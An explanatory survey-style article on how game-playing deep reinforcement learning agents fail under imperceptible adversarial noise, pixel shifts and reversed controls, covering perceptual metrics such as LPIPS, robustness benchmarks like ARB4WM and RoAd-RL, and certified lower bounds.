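# Sensitivity of game-playing neural networks to imperceptible input changes, pixel shifts and reversed controls

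## How a neural network plays a video game, and where its input can change

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network controls something and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) so that the score tends to rise. Video games have been a standard testing ground for the method since 2013 because they supply both a picture to react to and a score to improve. Many of the trained networks beat human experts, but their scores can collapse when the screen changes by an amount nobody can see, or when the game changes in a way that a person soon gets used to. Researchers have looked at three such changes in particular: noise computed to mislead the network, objects or whole screens moved by one or a few pixels, and reversed controls.

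Most of the experiments use games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s, and run them in an emulator called the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). Pong, among the simplest of these games, has one ball and two paddles that slide up and down. A player scores a point by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle. The game's own program moves one paddle and the agent moves the other. The agent is the trained network together with the rule that turns its output into game actions.

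### From the screen to the joystick

The emulator produces a 210-by-160-pixel colour picture sixty times a second. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned seven Atari games from the pixels alone. Their routine for reducing the picture, which later work has mostly kept, was to convert it to greyscale, shrink it to 110 by 84, and crop it to an 84-by-84 square that roughly covers the playing area. The crop was square because their graphics-card code required square inputs. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) resized the grey picture straight to 84 by 84 and scaled its brightness values to between 0 and 1.

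One still picture of Pong does not show which way the ball is going, so the program stacks the four latest pictures into a block of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. This block, called the observation, is the only input a DQN receives. It does not include the game's internal memory or any record of the buttons the agent has pressed.

The observation then passes through convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture and record how strongly each patch matches each filter. In the 2013 network, the first layer has 16 filters, each covering 8 by 8 pixels and moving four pixels at a time, so it produces 16 grids of 20 by 20 values. The second layer has 32 smaller filters and produces 32 grids of 9 by 9. A further layer of 256 units combines all 2,592 values, and the last layer has one output for each joystick action the game allows, between 4 and 18 depending on the game.

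Each output of a DQN estimates the future score if the agent takes a particular action now, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. If the estimates are 0.62 for "up" and 0.60 for "down", the paddle moves up, just as it would if they were 0.62 and 0.10. The size of the gap doesn't affect the choice, but when the gap is small, a slight change in the input can be enough to switch the action.

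The emulator usually holds each action for several frames, so the agent does not choose a new action on every frame. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) held each action for four frames, which gave the agent fifteen decisions per second of play. They also followed a common protocol in which the emulator has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

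### Learning from the score

The reward is the number that comes back after each action, normally the change in the score. In Pong it is +1 when the agent wins a point, −1 when it loses one, and 0 the rest of the time. The return is the total reward over a game. During training, most algorithms count later rewards for slightly less than immediate ones, so that the return from time $t$ onward is

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

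with a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1. In tests, researchers usually just add up the rewards. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so the undiscounted return lies between −21 and 21. The policy is the mapping from observations to actions, and training is a search for a policy with a high expected return.

This is harder than learning from labelled examples because a reward may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it, successive pictures are nearly identical, and the policy determines which pictures the network trains on. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent whose best action is currently "left", and whose training data therefore come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen.

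A DQN deals with delayed reward by estimating action values. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and playing as well as possible afterwards. Correct values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation. Training repeatedly nudges the left side toward the right side, until the network's current prediction roughly equals the reward it then gets plus its own best prediction one step later. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the algorithm stores the most recent million and trains on random samples from them. The agent also makes random moves while it learns, at first all the time and later one time in ten, so that it tries actions it would otherwise miss.

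Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The network outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the rest. "Better than expected" has a precise form, the advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the return to expect from situation $s$ under the current policy. Four methods of this family recur in the experiments on fragility:

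- **A3C.** Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran many copies of the agent in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. The copies are in different situations at any moment, which supplies the variety that a DQN gets from its store of old frames.
- **TRPO.** One oversized update can wreck a policy. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, put a hard limit on how far the action probabilities may move in a single update.
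- **PPO.** Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, got a similar effect with much simpler code. Their objective gives no extra credit for pushing an action's probability beyond about 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value.
- **IMPALA.** Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, had many actors send records of their play to a central learner. The learner's policy has usually moved on by the time a record arrives, so a correction, V-trace, reweights the old experience. Their larger network has 15 convolutional layers.

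The agents that come out of this are mostly specialists. The 2013 recipe was the same for every game, but according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, a network trained on one game could not play another well. (Espeholt and colleagues did train a single network on 57 Atari games at once, which is unusual.)

Researchers freeze the agent's weights after training, so it cannot learn during the test. Blüml and colleagues trained agents on 200 million frames of each original game, about 39 days of play at normal speed, and then tested them on altered games with no further training, which is called a zero-shot test. Their human volunteers had 10 to 15 minutes of practice on the original game, a 15-minute test on it, and 15 minutes on an altered version. The comparison is uneven in both directions, since the agents had far more practice but the people could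 keep learning during the test.

### Three places where a change can enter

At each step, the game holds a state $s$ in memory and draws a picture from it, which the program turns into an observation $o$. The policy maps $o$ to an action $a$. The game then follows its rules to a new state $s'$, with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$. One can disturb a frozen agent by altering the observation, the state, or the effect of the action.

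The **observation** can change while the game itself runs as usual. The network then receives $o + \eta$ instead of $o$, where the perturbation $\eta$ is a block of 28,224 numbers, kept small by some limit. Huang and colleagues show a Pong position in which a DQN agent picks a good action, but misses the ball and loses the point when a perturbation is added. They did this with two kinds of perturbation. One changes pixels all over the picture by a minute amount, and the other changes a few pixels a lot, painting a fake ball below the real one. In both cases the observation is false, but the ball's position in the game's memory is unchanged, and a person watching the television would see ordinary Pong.

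**The game state.** Suppose someone overwrites the memory cell that holds the ball's height, so that the ball is one pixel higher. The game draws the ball there, and it flies on and bounces from its new position. The observation changes, but it still shows the actual state of the game. Blüml and colleagues built HackAtari, a set of altered ALE games, by overwriting memory in this way, because the games' source code is not public. One variant moves the protective shields in Space Invaders, a game about shooting descending aliens, one or three pixels to the right. The agent's preprocessing shrinks the screen from 160 columns to 84, so a one-pixel move on the screen is about half a pixel in the observation. The network mainly receives a change of shade along the shields' edges.

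Some pixel shifts change only the observation. If a program moves the whole finished picture one pixel to the side before the network receives it, the game's memory stays the same. Some changes of state, meanwhile, are large. Anyone would notice the one in HackAtari's "lazy enemy" version of Pong within a rally or two, because the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling toward the agent. The program does this by resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous height.

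**The effect of actions.** With reversed controls, action $a$ does what another action $\sigma(a)$ used to do. In Pong, $\sigma$ swaps "up" and "down" and leaves the other actions unchanged, so the rules become $T(s' \mid s, \sigma(a))$. At the moment of the swap, the memory, the picture and all 28,224 input numbers stay the same. The network therefore gives the same output as before, and the paddle moves the wrong way.

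Later pictures differ from those of a normal game only because the play has gone differently. A player with normal controls who pushed the stick the other way could have produced each of them. A DQN receives no record of its own button presses, so nothing in its observation shows that the controls are reversed. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), cites work in which recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, can detect changes in the way the environment responds. Anyone who knew about the swap could easily correct it by exchanging the network's outputs for "up" and "down". The old policy would then work as well as before, without retraining any part of the network that processes the picture.

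Researchers classify these changes differently. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) separates attacks on observations, actions and the dynamics of the environment. Schott and colleagues use a broader split between perturbed inputs and altered dynamics, so a ball moved in memory and a pair of swapped buttons both count as altered dynamics. That split is too coarse for questions about perception, because only the moved ball changes the picture.

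The three kinds of change also differ in how easily a person would notice them. Computed noise can be completely invisible. Huang and colleagues report perturbations that vanish when the picture is stored in the usual 8-bit format, which has 256 levels of brightness. These perturbations still hurt the agent, because the network works with finer numbers than the file format does. A one-pixel shift is visible but easy to miss. Blüml and colleagues describe their moved shields as "often not even noticeable by humans", though this is a remark about the design of the variant, not the result of a perception test. A player would notice reversed controls at the first push of the stick.

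So reversed controls change what the agent's buttons do and leave its input unchanged at the first step. They are discussed alongside imperceptible changes and pixel shifts because all three are tested the same way: train an agent on the normal game, freeze it, alter one thing, and compare its loss of score with what a person would lose. But the failures need different explanations. An agent that misses the ball because of invisible noise has responded to something that should not have mattered. With reversed controls, the agent responds to the picture just as it did in training and fails because it cannot learn during the test that its buttons have changed.

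### Why a wrong move can cost more than a wrong label

In a game, the agent's action affects the next picture it sees, whereas a program that labels photographs gets the same next photograph even if it mistakes a cat for a dog. If the agent moves a paddle the wrong way for a few frames, the paddle ends up in the wrong part of the screen. The agent may seldom have met that situation in training, so its next choice may be worse.

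An identity that Schulman and colleagues use in deriving TRPO, and credit to earlier work by Kakade and Langford, makes this exact. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of the original policy and $J(\tilde\pi)$ for that of the disturbed one. Then

$$J(\tilde\pi) = J(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A_\pi(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The loss is the sum of the advantages of the actions the disturbed agent takes, averaged over the situations it reaches. This applies directly to noise, and it also applies to reversed controls, because an agent with swapped buttons is equivalent to one with normal buttons that always picks the opposite direction.

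The same paper gives a bound on how much the change of situations can add to the loss. If $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, and two policies differ on at most one action in a hundred in any situation, the extra loss is at most about four times the biggest advantage in the game. The bound grows with the square of the disagreement. It covers the worst case, and real losses may be far smaller.

They are often smaller because many moments in a game are forgiving. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a narrow bridge. In open ground, the agent can still recover when nearly all the information is stripped from its observation, but on the bridge the same loss makes crossing virtually impossible, however long the agent trains. Similarly, in Pong, a wrong move while the ball is flying toward the opponent has an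 advantage close to zero, since the agent has time to come back. In the last few frames before the ball reaches the agent's paddle, one wrong move can lose the point. The game then serves a new ball, so a single mistake seldom loses more than one point out of 21, and an agent has to make mistakes at the critical moment in many rallies to lose most of its score.

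## What makes a change imperceptible

Researchers usually call a perturbation imperceptible when it is small, and they measure its size with a norm, a formula that turns the whole block of changes into one number. Three norms are common. For a perturbation $\eta$ made up of $d$ values, they are

$$\|\eta\|_\infty = \max_i |\eta_i| \qquad \|\eta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \eta_i^2} \qquad \|\eta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\eta_i|$$

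The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance in 28,224 dimensions. The attacker may use any perturbation whose norm is within a budget ε.

To compare the norms fairly, Huang and colleagues set each norm's budget to the size, in that norm, of a change of ε in every value. The budgets are therefore ε for ℓ∞, $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ for ℓ2 and $\varepsilon d$ for ℓ1. If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and ε is 0.001, the budgets for an Atari observation are 0.001, 0.168 and 28.2.

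These budgets produce very different pictures. Under ℓ∞, the attacker shifts every pixel up or down by the same tiny amount, which at larger ε looks like fine grain over the whole screen. Under ℓ2, the attacker can change the pixels that affect the network most by a larger amount, so the grain is uneven. Under ℓ1, the attacker benefits from pushing a few pixels all the way to black or white. A budget of 28.2 allows 28 such pixels, or seven in each of the four stacked frames, which would look like specks or a small blob.

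### Less than one grey level

An 8-bit picture stores each brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. A change of 0.001 is roughly a quarter of a level. For example, the network receives a pixel at level 100 as 0.3922, and the attack raises it to 0.3932. When the program saves the picture again, it multiplies by 255, gets 100.26, and rounds to 100. Rounding removes any change smaller than half a level if the pixel started on a whole level.

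Huang and colleagues often saw agents lose half their score or more at ε = 0.001. An 8-bit screen cannot display a perturbation that small, so there is no need to test whether people can see it.

The same arithmetic limits who could carry out the attack. The emulator, an ordinary display and an ordinary camera all deal in whole levels, and decimals appear only when the program rescales the picture for the network. The attacker therefore has to alter the numbers inside the program, after that conversion. Anyone who tried to deliver the same pattern through a screen or a camera would lose it to rounding. (A camera pointed at a real scene might tip a few borderline pixels into the next level, but that would be a different and much cruder perturbation.)

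Perturbations with larger budgets survive rounding, which raises the question of whether people can see them. In Atari, the perturbation is added to the shrunken grey observation and never appears on the television, so "visible" has to mean visible to someone who looks at the network's input.

### Small but visible, large but easy to miss

The fake ball that Huang and colleagues produced in Pong is a good test of the norms. Suppose the ball covers four pixels in each of the four frames and is 0.6 brighter than the background. Its ℓ1 size is then 16 × 0.6 = 9.6, about a third of the 28.2 for the noise above, which no screen can show. Its ℓ∞ size is 600 times that of the noise. Huang and colleagues recommend the ℓ1 attack only where it does not matter if the change is visible.

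For shifted objects, by contrast, the norm overstates how visible the change is. HackAtari moves the shields in Space Invaders by one pixel, which is about half a pixel in the observation. This changes the brightness along their edges by up to half the contrast between shield and background. If that contrast is 0.6, the ℓ∞ size of the change is about 0.3, which is 300 times the 0.001 budget, yet the change is easy to miss. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about photographs, where a slight rotation or shift is almost indistinguishable to people but can be very large under a pixel norm. Removing a few important edges, on the other hand, can change what people see even when the change is small under the norm.

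If the game draws the agent's paddle in red instead of an equally bright green, both colours convert to the same grey value. The perturbation is therefore zero under every norm, and the agent plays exactly as before. A person sees the new colour immediately but also plays as before.

### Unseen, unnoticed or harmless

People call a change "imperceptible" when the eye cannot detect it, when a busy player overlooks it, and sometimes when a player sees it but can ignore it. Each of these claims needs a different test.

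Psychologists call the smallest change a person can detect the just-noticeable difference. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether any pixel norm predicts it in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* Online participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change step by step until they could just see it. If a norm matched human vision, all the just-noticeable changes to one photograph would be the same size when measured by that norm. In data from 42 participants who had passed attention checks, the sizes differed widely. On the panda, the median ℓ1 size was about 1,069,000 grey levels for one kind of computed noise and about 8,900 for scattered dots.

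One comparison in that experiment rules out every p-norm as a measure of visibility. If a perturbation changes $s$ values by the same amount $a$, its p-norm is $a\,s^{1/p}$. If any p-norm determined visibility, two perturbations with the same $s$ would become visible at the same $a$. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph. People needed a median change of 62 levels to see it when the values were scattered at random, but only 37 when they lay around the cat's eyes. Many participants never noticed a change to the red value of a single pixel, even at 128 levels.

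Those participants were looking for a difference, had no time limit, and could go back to the original. Someone playing Pong is watching the ball, and can miss a change that is well above the threshold of vision, though the closest evidence for this comes from still photographs.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) reports a test of photographs with altered colours or textures. Online workers saw an altered picture beside its original for three seconds and had to pick the realistic one. They chose the recoloured picture 47.6% of the time and the retextured one 43.3%, where 50% would mean that they could not tell the two apart. In *SCOOTER* (2025), however, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues tested three recolouring attacks and three that used image generators with 346 participants, and none of the six produced imperceptible pictures.

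One study required the average rating of how modified the altered pictures looked to be within 0.2 points of the average for real ones. This is stricter than just finding no difference, which can easily happen in a small study even when a difference exists, because it requires positive evidence that the two sets look alike.

A change can be noticeable but harmless, meaning that it doesn't hurt the player's score. Blüml and colleagues measured volunteers' scores on altered games. Their comparison doesn't depend on whether the volunteers spotted the alteration, because arguing that an agent is more brittle than a person only requires that the person keeps scoring. Claiming that an attack is stealthy also requires that the person misses it.

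### Distances meant to match human judgement

Pixel norms match human vision poorly, so several groups have looked for a better measure. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) collected human ratings of photographs altered by adversarial attacks and used them to evaluate fifteen alternatives.

Game researchers have mostly taken up LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced. It compares two pictures by the responses they produce inside a network trained on photographs. At each position $k$ in layer $l$, the network has a list of filter outputs. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, which gives $u_{l,k}$, takes the difference between the two pictures' lists, and multiplies it by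 weights $w_l$ that can be fitted to human judgements. It then squares the result, averages over positions and adds up the layers:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x,x')=\sum_l \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{k=1}^{N_l}\big\|\,w_l\odot\big(u_{l,k}(x)-u_{l,k}(x')\big)\big\|^2$$

where $N_l$ is the number of positions in the layer and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Blurring shows why this might help: it changes the look of a picture a great deal but its ℓ2 distance only a little.

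To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues showed people a small patch of a photograph with two distorted copies and asked which copy was closer to the original. The ℓ2 norm agreed with people's choices 63.2% of the time, and SSIM, an older measure that compares local brightness, contrast and structure, agreed 63.1% of the time. Three standard networks reached 67% to 69% before any fitting of the weights. People agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time, so the networks closed about half the gap between ℓ2 and the rate of agreement between people.

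That is an improvement, but it does not give a threshold between visible and invisible changes. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS correlated well with how easily people spotted seven kinds of attack. Sen and colleagues, however, found that distances inside a deep network also failed to predict the just-noticeable difference. These findings are compatible, because a measure can rank attacks in roughly the right order without having one threshold that works for all of them. *CLPIPS* (2026) warns that general-purpose measures of this kind may not match human judgement in particular settings. All these studies used judgements of photographs or generated images, which look different from the flat blocks of colour on an Atari screen.

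*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) used LPIPS on Atari games to compare computed noise with simple changes such as shifting the whole picture by one or two pixels. The shifted picture had the lower LPIPS distance in all five games. The distances were 0.25 for the shift and 0.61 for the noise in Pong, and 0.049 and 0.066 in Bank Heist. A pixel norm would probably reverse the order, because the method that produced the noise keeps that norm as small as it can.

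Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, raise a more basic objection to pixel norms. In a driving simulator, they added noise of up to 15/255 per pixel value. The noise was easy to see but did not move the pedestrians in the image. A limit on pixel changes that is loose enough to make an attack visible can therefore still be too tight to let it change what the image depicts.

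The SHIFT attack, which is unrelated to pixel shifts, uses a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise in steps, to draw false frames that the game could plausibly have produced. One version, SHIFT-O, stays close to the true course of play but can delete a pedestrian, or add a car in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. The other, SHIFT-I, generates a consistent run of play that never happened.

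For attacks that change the picture's meaning, Sun and colleagues judge an alteration by whether the frame looks like part of the game, follows from earlier frames, and is close to what is really there, rather than by its size. They argue that existing attacks of this kind must sacrifice either consistency with earlier frames or accuracy. Whether anyone could notice the alteration then depends on what they can compare the frame with. For example, a driver who sees only an image of the road with a pedestrian removed would not know to look for that pedestrian.

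They also measured several changes to Freeway with LPIPS and SSIM:

| Change to the picture | LPIPS (0 = identical) | SSIM (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| Computed noise, up to 1/255 per value | 0.0018 | 0.997 |
| Computed noise, up to 15/255 per value | 0.167 | 0.746 |
| Whole picture moved one pixel | 0.074 | 0.605 |
| SHIFT-O | 0.0008 | 0.999 |
| SHIFT-I | 0.0175 | 0.990 |

The one-pixel shift is a smaller change than the coarse noise according to LPIPS, but a larger one according to SSIM. Zhang and colleagues note that SSIM was not designed for cases where things move, so LPIPS may be more reliable here, but nobody has checked this on game screens.

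The SHIFT-O row looks even stranger, because an attack that can add a whole car scores better on both measures than noise of a single grey level. Averaging surely explains part of this. A car covers a small part of the picture, and the figures are averages over many frames, some of which the attack may hardly alter. I would not take a low LPIPS distance as evidence that a player would miss the car.

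### What the game studies checked

Huang and colleagues say their perturbations "do not interfere with human perception", but they report no test on people. The rounding argument is enough to support this claim for ε = 0.001, but for the larger values of ε they use, the only support is the limit on the perturbation's norm.

Korkmaz calls the shifts and rotations "visually imperceptible" based on LPIPS distances and sample pictures. Sun and colleagues reply that this is true only of the smaller changes. They say people can easily detect a three-degree rotation in Pong, or a shift of one pixel along one axis and two along the other. They also support their claim with pictures, and neither side tested human participants.

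The practice of using pixel norms to judge whether a change is imperceptible came from research on image classifiers. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers in that field and found that 27 used pixel norms. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match perception, and the rest gave no reason.

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, tested whether people could detect attacks, but used two simpler tasks instead of Atari games. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole, and in Pendulum, the agent swings a pendulum upright and holds it there. Ten graduate students watched an introductory video of each system and then judged whether short clips showed the same system. They rejected 34% of the untouched clips and more than 80% of the clips under two standard norm-limited attacks.

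The third attack in the study had the same budget, 0.2, but its designers had also trained it to keep the false observations consistent with the system's normal motion. The students rejected only 32% of those clips, about the same as with no attack. With ten participants the percentages are rough, and a budget of 0.2 on these tasks is not comparable to 0.2 on pixels. Still, attacks with equal budgets differed greatly in visibility because of how things moved. A norm or an LPIPS distance computed on one frame at a time cannot measure that. In Pong, a ball drawn one pixel too high in every frame would still move smoothly, while a ball drawn alternately one pixel too high and one pixel too low would visibly jitter, even though both are off by one pixel in every frame.

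## How loss of performance is measured

A norm measures how much a perturbation changes the picture, but not how many points the player loses as a result. Computed noise can have any size, so researchers can increase it step by step and plot the score at each level. Changes to the game itself have no such scale. The cars in Freeway either move or stand still, and the controls are either swapped or normal, so researchers can only compare the scores before and after the change.

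### An adversary that changes only what the agent sees

Experiments with a budget share a formal setting, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It consists of an ordinary game and an adversary $\nu$. At each step, the adversary replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$, which it may choose from everything within the budget. The agent picks its action from the false state, while the game awards points and moves on from the true one. The expected return of a frozen policy $\pi$ from state $s$ onward is then

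$$V_\nu(s)=\sum_a \pi\big(a\mid \nu(s)\big)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V_\nu(s')\Big]$$

The adversary enters only through the policy. The reward $r$ and the rules $T$ still use the true state. (In Atari games, the adversary alters the observation drawn from the state, but the structure is the same.)

This setting covers only changes to the observation. A change in the game's memory alters $s$ itself, and reversed controls alter $T$.

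Ideally, one would measure the agent's return against the worst possible adversary. Because the agent is frozen, finding that adversary is itself a decision problem, in which the moves are false pictures and the reward is whatever the agent loses. With 28,224 numbers in every observation, an exact solution is out of reach. Researchers can still approach the worst case from both sides. If $J(\pi,\nu)$ is the expected return under adversary $\nu$, then

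$$\text{guaranteed bound}\;\le\;\min_\nu J(\pi,\nu)\;\le\;\text{expected return under any particular attack}$$

An attack experiment shows that the return can fall at least to a certain level, and a guarantee gives a level below which it cannot fall.

### Return against budget

The experimenter runs an attack at several budgets, starting from zero, and plots the average return over many games at each budget. The curve starts at the agent's normal score and usually falls.

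The plot should also include a curve for random noise under the same limit. If random noise does as much damage as the attack, the agent plays badly from poor images in general, but if it does little, the damage comes from the particular pattern the attacker computed.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, made this comparison for four agents of the Dreamer family, which learn a model of how their surroundings behave and train on imagined play inside it. The agents worked from camera pictures on 20 simulated tasks, ten from MetaWorld (robot arms) and ten from the DeepMind Control Suite (balancing, walking, reaching). None was an Atari game. The benchmark reduces each curve to the area under it. With budgets $\varepsilon_0<\dots<\varepsilon_K$ and average return $R(\varepsilon_k)$ at each,

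$$\text{AUC}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{R(\varepsilon_k)+R(\varepsilon_{k+1})}{2}\,(\varepsilon_{k+1}-\varepsilon_k)\qquad \text{nAUC}=\frac{\text{AUC}}{(\varepsilon_K-\varepsilon_0)\,C}$$

where $C$ is the top of the scoring scale, 1,000 in the Control Suite and 1 (success every time) in MetaWorld. An agent that always reached the top score would get an nAUC of 1.

| Agent | Control Suite, random noise | Control Suite, computed noise | MetaWorld, random noise | MetaWorld, computed noise |
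|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 0.804 | 0.402 | 0.916 | 0.548 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.819 | 0.421 | 0.873 | 0.651 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 0.763 | 0.382 | 0.930 | 0.656 |
| Dreamer-Pro | 0.597 | 0.301 | 0.626 | 0.389 |

In the Control Suite, computed noise left each agent with about half the area it kept under random noise. The attack in this table makes what the network infers from the current picture differ from what it predicted from earlier ones. It did the most damage of the study's five attacks in only 4 of 80 agent-task pairs, so it was not a specially chosen worst case.

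The area under the curve is convenient, but curves with different shapes can have the same area. An agent whose score falls evenly to zero gets 0.5, and so does one that plays perfectly up to just under half the maximum budget and then collapses. The area also depends on the largest budget in the experiment, because extending the tests past the point where the agent fails lowers the average.

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) instead divides the area under the curve by that of the same agent's run without an attack, so 1.0 means no loss. ARB4WM uses the same divisor for every agent, so an agent that starts from a lower score gets a lower nAUC even if the noise has no effect. Dreamer-Pro scored 859 out of 1,000 in the Control Suite before any attack, so its nAUC would have been about 0.86 even with no loss. Results from the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable, although both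 measures are called normalised area under the curve.

Dividing by the agent's own score can mislead when that score is poor. RoAd-RL tests agents on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and on a simulated highway. Its PPO agent on Lunar Lander had ratios between 1.28 and 1.47 under three attacks, which would suggest that the attacks improved its play. Mohan and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, since the agent was close to random play to begin with and a little noise sometimes helped.

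The PPO agent on the highway also looks suspicious because it scored exactly 1.000 under every attack, with and without every defence, including two defences that cut another agent's result to about 0.32 and 0.15. A policy that chose the same action whatever it observed would produce the same scores. That may not be the explanation, but a normalised loss should be reported with the raw score and some check that the agent uses its input.

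### Why a weak attack makes an agent look robust

Any attack gives only an upper limit on the worst-case return, so a high score under attack can mean either a robust agent or a poor attack. RoAd-RL reports an example from Lunar Lander, with an agent trained by soft actor-critic (SAC), a method for continuous controls such as a throttle. The agent scored 0.967 under a one-step attack, which alone would have made it look nearly immune, but only 0.590 under an attack that takes ten smaller steps and recomputes the direction each time.

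More steps do not always make a stronger attack, however. The DQN agent in the same game scored 0.793 under the one-step attack and 0.848 under the ten-step one. The step size may explain this. By default, each of the ten steps in RoAd-RL covers a tenth of the budget, so an input value reaches the limit only if all ten steps push it the same way, whereas the one-step attack pushes every value to the limit at once. The sensible procedure is to run several attacks and report the lowest result. (The DQN and SAC figures should not be used to rank the two agents, because RoAd-RL limits the noise by ℓ∞ for the first and ℓ2 for the second.)

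The attacker's objective also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that the most damaging attack in ARB4WM was usually one that lowered the network's estimate of its future reward (32 of 80 pairs) or made its choice of action more random (28 pairs). Pushing the policy away from its normal choice was the most damaging in only 12 pairs. Comparisons also require the same timing. On four Control Suite tasks, the attack in the table above left Dreamer with an area of 0.585 when it altered every frame and 0.963 when it altered every sixth frame.

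If the agent has a defence, such as a filter that cleans the picture, the attacker has to take the filter into account. ARB4WM measures how much of the lost return a defence restores:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{R_{\text{defended}}-R_{\text{attacked}}}{R_{\text{clean}}-R_{\text{attacked}}}$$

A defence is rated 0 if it did not help, 1 if it restored the normal score, and below 0 if it lowered the score further. JPEG compression and a median filter did best against noise computed for the undefended agent, but they lost much of their benefit when the attacker computed the noise with the defence in place.

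The 2026 benchmarks use fixed test settings to try to remove these sources of disagreement. RoAd-RL tests every combination of agent, attack and defence at the same five budgets from 0 to 0.05. It uses three random seeds and plays 40 games for each seed and budget, or 600 games per combination. ARB4WM averages 20 runs with fixed seeds, runs iterative attacks for ten steps, and specifies which frames the attacker may alter. It also includes the random-noise control, which is missing from RoAd-RL's published comparison. A fixed set of attacks makes results comparable, but a stronger attack outside the set could still lower all of them.

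### Guaranteed lower bounds

Certification calculates a lower bound on the return that holds under any attack within the budget, rather than trying individual attacks. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) review several ways of calculating such bounds in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*.

A method called CARRL passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If every input may vary by ε, CARRL calculates, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each output. The agent then takes the action whose lowest possible value is highest. Another framework, CROP, calculates how far an attacker would have to move each observation to change the agent's chosen action. This distance depends on the gap between the two highest action values, so a decision between actions valued at 0.62 and 0.60 gets a much weaker guarantee than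 one between actions valued at 0.62 and 0.10.

Guarantees for a whole game usually rely on smoothing. The designer adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation, on purpose. If σ is large compared with the attacker's perturbation, the noisy observations with and without the attack have almost the same distribution, and the agent must behave almost the same way on average. For a budget ε under the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm, the probability of any event can differ between the two cases by at most

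$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the return always lies between 0 and 1, the average return can fall by no more than this amount. Take σ = 0.05 and a smoothed agent that averages 0.9. For ε = 0.05 the formula gives 0.38, so the agent is certain to average at least 0.52. For ε = 0.1 the guarantee drops to 0.22, and for ε = 0.2 it is worthless, because the possible loss (0.95) is larger than the score.

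The guarantee covers the smoothed agent, which always plays with noise in its input and may score lower than the original. It is based on sampled games, so it holds with high probability rather than certainty; Li and colleagues use a confidence level of 99%. A low bound doesn't prove that an agent is fragile, since the calculation may be too pessimistic.

The budget means something different here, too. Li and colleagues limit the perturbations of the whole episode together:

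$$\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\delta_t\|_p^p\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon$$

In most attack experiments, including ARB4WM, the attacker gets a new budget for every frame. An attacker with a budget of 1 for the whole game who changed each value by 0.001, an ℓ2 size of 0.168 per Atari observation, would use it up in 35 decisions, or less than two and a half seconds of play. A guarantee at ε = 1 is therefore of little use against an attacker who adds imperceptible noise throughout the game.

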